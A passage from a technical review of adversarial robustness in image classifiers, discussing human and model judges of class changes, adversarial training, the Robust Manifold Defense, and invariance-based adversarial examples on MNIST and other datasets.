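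A vision-language model can do the raters' task almost unchanged. It receives the image and a list of the classes plus "none of these", and picks one. It was trained on far more varied images than an MNIST classifier was, so it probably shares fewer of that classifier's errors. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it can reject an unreadable image. The precautions for human raters also apply, including not revealing the image's original class.

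The voting rule in Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 study allowed GPT-4 and one person with low confidence to outvote two other people. Such a rule needs separate evidence that the voting model labels attacked images the way people do.

Fazlija and colleagues compared a later model, GPT-4o, with people on a related task, judging whether images look modified. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as a valid adversarial example that people don't rate as noticeably more modified than real photographs. To test this added condition, they collected over 34,000 ratings from 346 people, using 3,000 real photographs and 7,000 attacked ones. Three of the attacks change colours and three use diffusion models. People noticed all six attacks. GPT-4o consistently flagged the images from four, so Fazlija and colleagues recommend it as a preliminary screen.

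The result supports using GPT-4o to discard crude attacks before paying human raters. It does not show how well GPT-4o judges the class of an image, because four out of six counts attacks rather than individual images, and the task was not to name the class. GPT-4o needs a separate test for that, and so does any newer model, even one that is much better at other tasks.

### Calibrating a judge

An imperfect judge can still save work if people label a random sample of the images it has judged. The estimate for all the images is then

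share of class changes = judge's share over all images + (people's share − judge's share) in the labelled sample.

The second part corrects the judge's average error, whatever its cause. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 images that fool a classifier, and the judge marks 25% of them as having changed class. People then label 400 of the 10,000. They see a change in 30 images that the judge marked as unchanged, and no change in 10 that it marked as changed. The correction is (30 − 10)/400, or 5 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 25% to 30%.

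The 95% interval for the judge-assisted estimate is about 3 points either side. With the 400 human labels alone it would be about 4.5 points, and matching the judge-assisted interval would take about 860 labels. So a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of images saves about half the labelling. A judge that disagreed on 22% of images, equally often in each direction, would save none, because the correction would be as uncertain as an estimate from the human labels alone.

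Researchers choosing a judge need more than its overall rate of agreement with people. If 95% of the images kept their class, a program that always outputs "kept" has a 95% agreement rate but detects no changes. Researchers should report separately how many real changes the judge misses and how many unchanged images it rejects. They should also break both down by pairs of digits, because a judge may detect every 4 that becomes a 7 but miss most 4s that become 9s.

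These rates also apply only to the attack on which they were measured. On MNIST, DAIV agreed with people on 40% of the images from DLFuzz but on only 11% of those from DeepXplore, although both tools alter pixels and started from the same digit. The labelled sample therefore has to come from the attack and defence under study and, if the judge steers the search, from a search run with that judge.

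## Defences that learn to ignore real changes of class

Checking which class people see in an altered image can also lower a defence's measured accuracy. If an attack turns a 4 into a 9 and the defence still answers 4, that answer is now counted as wrong. An accurate classifier should rarely make this error, but most defences train the classifier to keep the old label on altered images, which can make the error common.

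### Training with the old label

Adversarial training gives every attacked image the label of its original. Let ε*(x) be the distance from an image x to the nearest image that people put in another class. If the largest distance allowed in training, ε, is below ε*(x), the copied label is right. If ε is larger, the attack can, for example, turn a 4 into a 9 that still carries the label 4. It will tend to do this because it maximises the loss, and an accurate classifier has a high loss on a clear 9 labelled 4. A network that fits these examples learns to classify some 9s as 4s.

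Tramèr and colleagues show that no choice of ε avoids both kinds of error when the distance measure doesn't match human perception. An ε below ε*(x) leaves the network vulnerable to larger changes that don't alter the class, and an ε above it trains the network to ignore a change that does.

Using a generator to make the training images doesn't remove the problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes training with a learned model of natural variation, such as one that adds different amounts of snow to a photograph. This training requires the altered image to keep its label, as ordinary adversarial training does. Adding snow doesn't change the correct label, but a generator of all ten digits has also learned how the digits differ from one another. When Stutz and colleagues trained networks with a shared generator of this kind, ordinary accuracy fell slightly.

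Defense-VAE trains a VAE to reconstruct the clean original from the attacked image, so its training target is the old picture rather than the old label. If an attack has made a 4 look like a 9, the VAE learns to turn that image back into a 4, and it may also turn a similar-looking real 9 into a 4. The pixel-space attacks used in its training probably don't change many digits this much, but latent-space attacks might.

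### The objective of the Robust Manifold Defense

Jalal and colleagues built a defence from their Overpowered Attack, which searches for two nearby generated images with different classifier outputs. Their Robust Manifold Defense chooses the network weights θ to minimise

μ · max L(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) + (1 − μ) · average of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the maximum runs over all pairs of codes with ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ 2η + 2ε. As before, η is the allowed error of the generator and ε the attack budget. The average runs over the real training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms.

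Like the attack's formula, the pair term uses no labels, so it penalises the classifier for giving different outputs to two nearby images even if they show different digits. With η = 1 and ε = 1.5, for example, the two images may be 5 apart, while the closest MNIST digits of different classes in the sample described earlier are 3.03 apart. A clear 4 and a clear 9 could therefore form an allowed pair, and the term would penalise the classifier for classifying both correctly.

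If the pair term were the whole objective, the best classifier would ignore its input. A continuous generator connects every 4 to every 9 by a path of images that can be divided into steps shorter than the limit. If the outputs must agree at both ends of every step, they must agree along the whole path. The term for real images prevents this, so the trained classifier is a compromise between the two terms. Jalal and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that a poor generator requires a large η, which could make the classifier "overly defensive".

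On MNIST, they used the pair term sparingly:

1. Train a network by the method of Mądry and colleagues with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5.
2. Find 50 pairs with the Overpowered Attack and take one small training step to bring their outputs together.
3. Repeat the ordinary adversarial training for five passes through the data.
4. Go back to step 2, for about ten rounds in all.

This amounts to about 500 pairs, compared with about 2.75 million ordinary attacked images. Jalal and colleagues think the pairs disturb the network enough for further training to find a better solution. They report that too many pairs can reduce the classifier to random guessing, which they attribute to overfitting to flaws in the generated images. A classifier pushed towards the same output for every image would also end up guessing.

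### 96.26% and 95.21%

The table gives the accuracy on attacked MNIST test digits, scored against their original labels. The attack ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on the pixels. All three networks trained with a budget of 1.5. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| ℓ2 budget of the attack | Mądry and colleagues' method | TRADES | Robust Manifold Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
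| 2.5 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |

Raising the budget to 2.5 lowered the accuracy of the other two networks by 14 and 22 percentage points, but that of the Robust Manifold Defense by only about one. The defense may have learned to read digits much as people do. Or it may have learned to keep its answer even when the digit changes, which would raise its score in the same way. The attack may also have got stuck, as earlier attacks on Defense-GAN did. Using 100 steps instead of 40 lowered the accuracy only to 95.16%, but more steps don't help if the gradient is misleading.

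The distances between test digits limit how high the true score can be. If two test digits of different classes are less than 5 apart, the image halfway between them is within 2.5 of both. The classifier can give that image only one label, so at least one of the two digits must count as a failure at this budget. A score of 95.21% means 479 failures among the 10,000 test digits. If the test set contains more than 479 such pairs, with no image in more than one pair, the attack must have missed some failures. Counting these pairs would not require collecting human labels.

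Jalal and colleagues stress that they measured robustness on the original test images rather than generated ones. Their figures can therefore be compared with earlier results and are not inflated by easy generated digits. But the attack still alters the test images, and the score still uses the old labels, so it cannot detect when a classifier ignores a real change of class.

They also present their gender classifier's softer outputs on borderline faces as a benefit of the training. The classifier had not collapsed either, since it classified 90% of unaltered faces correctly when combined with the search for the nearest generated image, compared with 84% before the training. But robust accuracy counts only the top class, so a network that gives a clear 9 a 55% probability of being a 4 is still wrong, even though its output is soft. The MNIST results don't include confidences, so they don't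 show whether this happened.

### Making a small change that people notice

Jacobsen and colleagues in 2019 and Tramèr and colleagues in 2020 measured this error directly by reversing the usual attack. They changed images slightly so that people saw a different digit, then checked whether the classifier's answer changed too.

They first showed on a problem with known labels that each kind of attack misses errors that the other finds. The problem is the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues in 500 dimensions, and the classifier ignores ten of the coordinates but is almost perfect on random points. From a point on the outer sphere, an attacker can shrink the 490 coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarge the other ten to stay on the sphere, which fools the classifier without changing the class. From a point on the inner sphere, the attacker can enlarge only the ten ignored coordinates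 until the point reaches the outer sphere, which changes the class but not the classifier's answer. Neither attack works from the other sphere.

A simple defence for MNIST has the same weakness. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes faint noise with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker can draw the extra strokes of a 4 onto a 1 in grey just below the rounding threshold. Rounding erases these strokes, so the network receives the original 1 even though people see a 4.

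For digits in general, Tramèr and colleagues used an automatic procedure that doesn't use the classifier under test. One version keeps the number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 distance) small.

1. Take the training digits of every other class and try small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. Pick the result that differs from the source digit in the fewest pixels.
2. Mark the pixels that differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into connected-looking regions by a clustering method.
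3. Copy different combinations of these regions onto the source digit. A generator that takes the class as an input helps to score how plausible each candidate is as the new digit.

Turning an 8 into a 3, for instance, may require changing only the region that opens the loops. Selecting regions halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels. The ℓ∞ version blends the source digit towards a digit of a chosen class, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

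Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The table shows how often the changes altered the class.

| Kind of change | Automatic | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (ℓ0) | 55% | – |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞ budget 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The 55% is probably a little high. The 2020 paper reports that at least 70% of viewers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images and on the old label for 34, with no consensus on 18. Those counts add up to 107. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, so the 55% may come from a simple plurality. The gap between 37% and 88% at a budget of 0.4 matters more, because it shows how many possible class changes the automatic search missed.

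### How often the networks agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the images that had changed class. The sparse Fourier network in the table was designed to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS (analysis by synthesis) has one VAE for each digit and picks the digit whose VAE best fits the picture. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. "Robust accuracy" is the usual score under an ordinary attack, and "agreement" is the share of class-changed images that the network gave the new label.

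| Network | Robust accuracy, 25 pixels | Agreement, few pixels | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement, ℓ∞ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| Sparse Fourier | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 2.0 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

The two networks with the highest robust accuracy at 0.3 never recognised the new digit. At 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% but agreed with people on only 8% of the changed images. The pattern is less consistent for changes to a few pixels, where Binary-ABS was the most robust network but agreed with people more often than two of the others.

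These percentages come from few images. If 21 of the 100 images at 0.3 changed class, each counts for about five percentage points. The comparison with an undefended network also depends on the choice of baseline. In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their baseline scored 54% on the pixel changes and 0% at 0.3, so two of the defended networks did slightly better on the pixel changes and none did worse at 0.3. The 2020 baseline, a residual network, scored 80% and 33%, while the defended networks' scores on the pixel changes stayed the same.

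A second experiment gives better evidence that the training is responsible. Tramèr and colleagues trained one network design with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the training budget grew, robust accuracy rose and agreement with people on the class-changed images fell. The harm extended beyond the training budget. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 ignored class changes of size at least 0.3 more often than an undefended network did, although it had little robustness to ordinary attacks of that size.

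### A certificate for the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues (2019) built a certified defence for MNIST that provably keeps its correct answer on 87% of the test digits under any change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 of their automatically generated examples at that budget. It gave 96 of them their original label but agreed with people on only 63. On the examples made by hand, agreement fell to 12%, about the same as random guessing.

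Reported accuracy was 96% and true-label accuracy was 63%. The proof is mathematically correct, but it guarantees that the network gives the original label to every image within the budget, so the network must misclassify any of those images that has become a different digit.

### Overly robust features

Although these networks are trained to ignore real changes of class, they still classify ordinary digits well. This is partly because two MNIST digits of different classes usually differ by almost the full brightness range in at least one pixel, so the regions of size 0.4 around them seldom overlap. The training data therefore contains few contradictions, even though those regions include images that people would read as other digits.

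A network also needs a pattern that predicts the label and remains after such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues call such a pattern an overly robust feature and show how one can arise in an artificial task with two classes, z = +1 and z = −1.

- The number x₁ is z/2, and its sign defines the true class.
- The number x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- Another d numbers follow normal distributions with mean z/√d and variance k.

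In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ has the right sign only 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless for predicting the class. Datasets are cleaner because their makers remove odd cases, and Tramèr and colleagues model this by setting k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ has the right sign about 95% of the time. They also let a small share δ of the labels be wrong, so that no network can learn the task perfectly from x₁.

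An ordinary classifier trained on this data predicts the true class with probability at least 1 − δ, but changes of order 1/√d spread over the many weak numbers can fool it. If training requires robustness to changes of up to 0.99 in every number, the classifier can't rely on x₁, because a change of just over 0.5 flips its sign. It can still use x₂, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 1 − α/2, or 95% in this example, but it ignores x₁, the one number that defines the class.

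For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues mention the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it. The certified network shows that some patterns of this kind exist in MNIST, because it is accurate on ordinary test digits and provably stable over changes that people can see. The artificial task doesn't prove that any particular network uses such a count.

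### Changes of shape in photographs

This is harder to measure directly on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that some CIFAR-10 defences trained for ℓ∞ changes of 32/255 already ignore real changes of class. They suspect this because other researchers had used changes of that size to turn images of one class gradually into another.

Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Distributional Robustness*, tested a related effect of adversarial training on ImageNet. They altered both the latent code and the internal values of a large GAN, layer by layer. Changes to early layers affect coarse features such as an object's shape or position, while changes to late layers affect fine texture. They gradually allowed larger changes until the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label. The table gives the average size of change needed, so a higher number means a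 more robust classifier.

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Last six layers (fine) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training in ℓ2 | 33 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, adversarial training in ℓ∞ | 29 | 102 | 35 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training | 97 | 24 | 36 |

Adversarial training made the same network design far more robust to fine changes but reduced its robustness to coarse ones by about two thirds. Dunn and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks rely mainly on texture. A network trained to ignore faint noise has to rely on larger features, which may be just as unreliable. Their description of pixel-space adversarial training as counterproductive holds only for coarse changes. When the search could use every layer, the adversarially trained networks withstood changes about eight times as large as the ordinary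 ResNet50 did. On MNIST, the training did not affect robustness to coarse changes.

A labeller who didn't know the purpose of the study removed images that no longer showed their original class. In the remaining errors, therefore, the classifier changed its prediction even though the class had stayed the same. These errors show that greater robustness to noise can reduce robustness to changes of shape, but not how often these networks ignore a change from one class to another.

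### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to report both kinds of error, so that a defence cannot gain by giving the same answer to everything. Two theoretical papers from 2025 only partly correct the usual score. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* defines an adversarial perturbation as one that leaves the true label unchanged. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* defines a separate error rate that excludes changes to the true label, and treats the standard robust error as an upper bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks. Both definitions avoid penalising a classifier for correctly following a real change of class, but they do not penalise it for missing one, so a constant classifier would still look robust on every image it classified correctly.

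Another proposal is to set the budget more carefully. Jacobsen and colleagues note that one budget for a whole dataset may not work, because some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A 0 could have a larger budget than a 4 that is nearly closed at the top. Ideally, each image's budget would be just below ε*(x), but finding that distance exactly requires knowing where people's answers change. Half the distance to the nearest training digit of another class is easy to compute and keeps the regions around training digits of different classes from overlapping, but it doesn't ensure that people still see the original digit throughout each region. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets below 0.1 ignored more class changes than an undefended network did, so cautious budgets don't fully solve the problem.

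They had more success with data augmentation, which adds harmless variation to the training images. In the artificial task, randomising x₂ would force the classifier to use x₁. On MNIST, they rotated and shifted each digit slightly before attacking it. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often on the class-changed images. High robust accuracy at large budgets also became harder to reach, as it should if the budget allows real changes of class. But the networks trained with large budgets still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

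The most direct remedy is to train on the changed images with their new labels. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) did this with 500 digits made by Tramèr and colleagues' automatic procedure and labelled by ten people. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tested each network on 100 digits altered by ordinary attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and on the class-changed digits that Tramèr and colleagues had made by hand.

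| Training | Clean digits | Ordinary attack | Agreement on class-changed digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then relabelled digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the relabelled digits afterwards undid much of the protection against ordinary attacks. Mixing the two kinds of image in every round worked better. It recovered 13 of the 22 points of agreement that adversarial training had lost, but lost ten points under the ordinary attack. If both tests count equally, the mixed network averages 75.0% and the adversarially trained one 73.4%, but the difference is too small to trust with so few test images. None of the retrained networks reached the ordinary network's 80% agreement.

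Rauter and colleagues also trained on the labels supplied by the automatic procedure, which they describe as those of the starting images. This reduced the ordinary network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 25.9%. If that description is right, we would expect such harm, because the network was taught the old label for a changed digit. But accuracy on clean digits also fell, to 7.9%, so the retraining damaged the network more generally. Training on people's labels for the same number of images left clean accuracy at 95.0%.

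### Evidence for defences against latent-space attacks

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), the most recent related study, describes attacks that make an image unrecognisable without changing the classifier's output. Detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none of these images. A detector that compares the network's internal values with those for ordinary images flagged all of them until the attack was adapted to account for that detector. The study found no correlation between a network's resistance to ordinary attacks and its resistance to this one, whereas Tramèr and colleagues found that robust networks do worse. However, the attack succeeded almost every time, so there was little variation in resistance to correlate. Most of its images also no longer show any class, while Tramèr and colleagues required a clear new one.

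No published study seems to have measured how often defences against latent-space attacks, including Defense-GAN, Defense-VAE, MAD-VAE and the Robust Manifold Defense, ignore a real change of class. The nearest evidence for the Robust Manifold Defense is a network that Tramèr and colleagues tested after adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. It recognised the new digit in 27% of the images with a few changed pixels. ABS, which also uses generative models, recognised it in 58%. Neither was trained on pairs of generated images, so their results may not carry over.

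A first test of the Robust Manifold Defense would take little work, because Jalal and colleagues have published their trained MNIST classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues have published their altered digits with people's labels. However, changing 25 pixels by at least half the brightness range gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 or more, so most of those digits probably lie outside the budgets that Jalal and colleagues tested. To find out whether the 95.21% includes wrong answers, someone would have to make new class-changing images within an ℓ2 distance of 2.5 from real test digits and ask people to label them.
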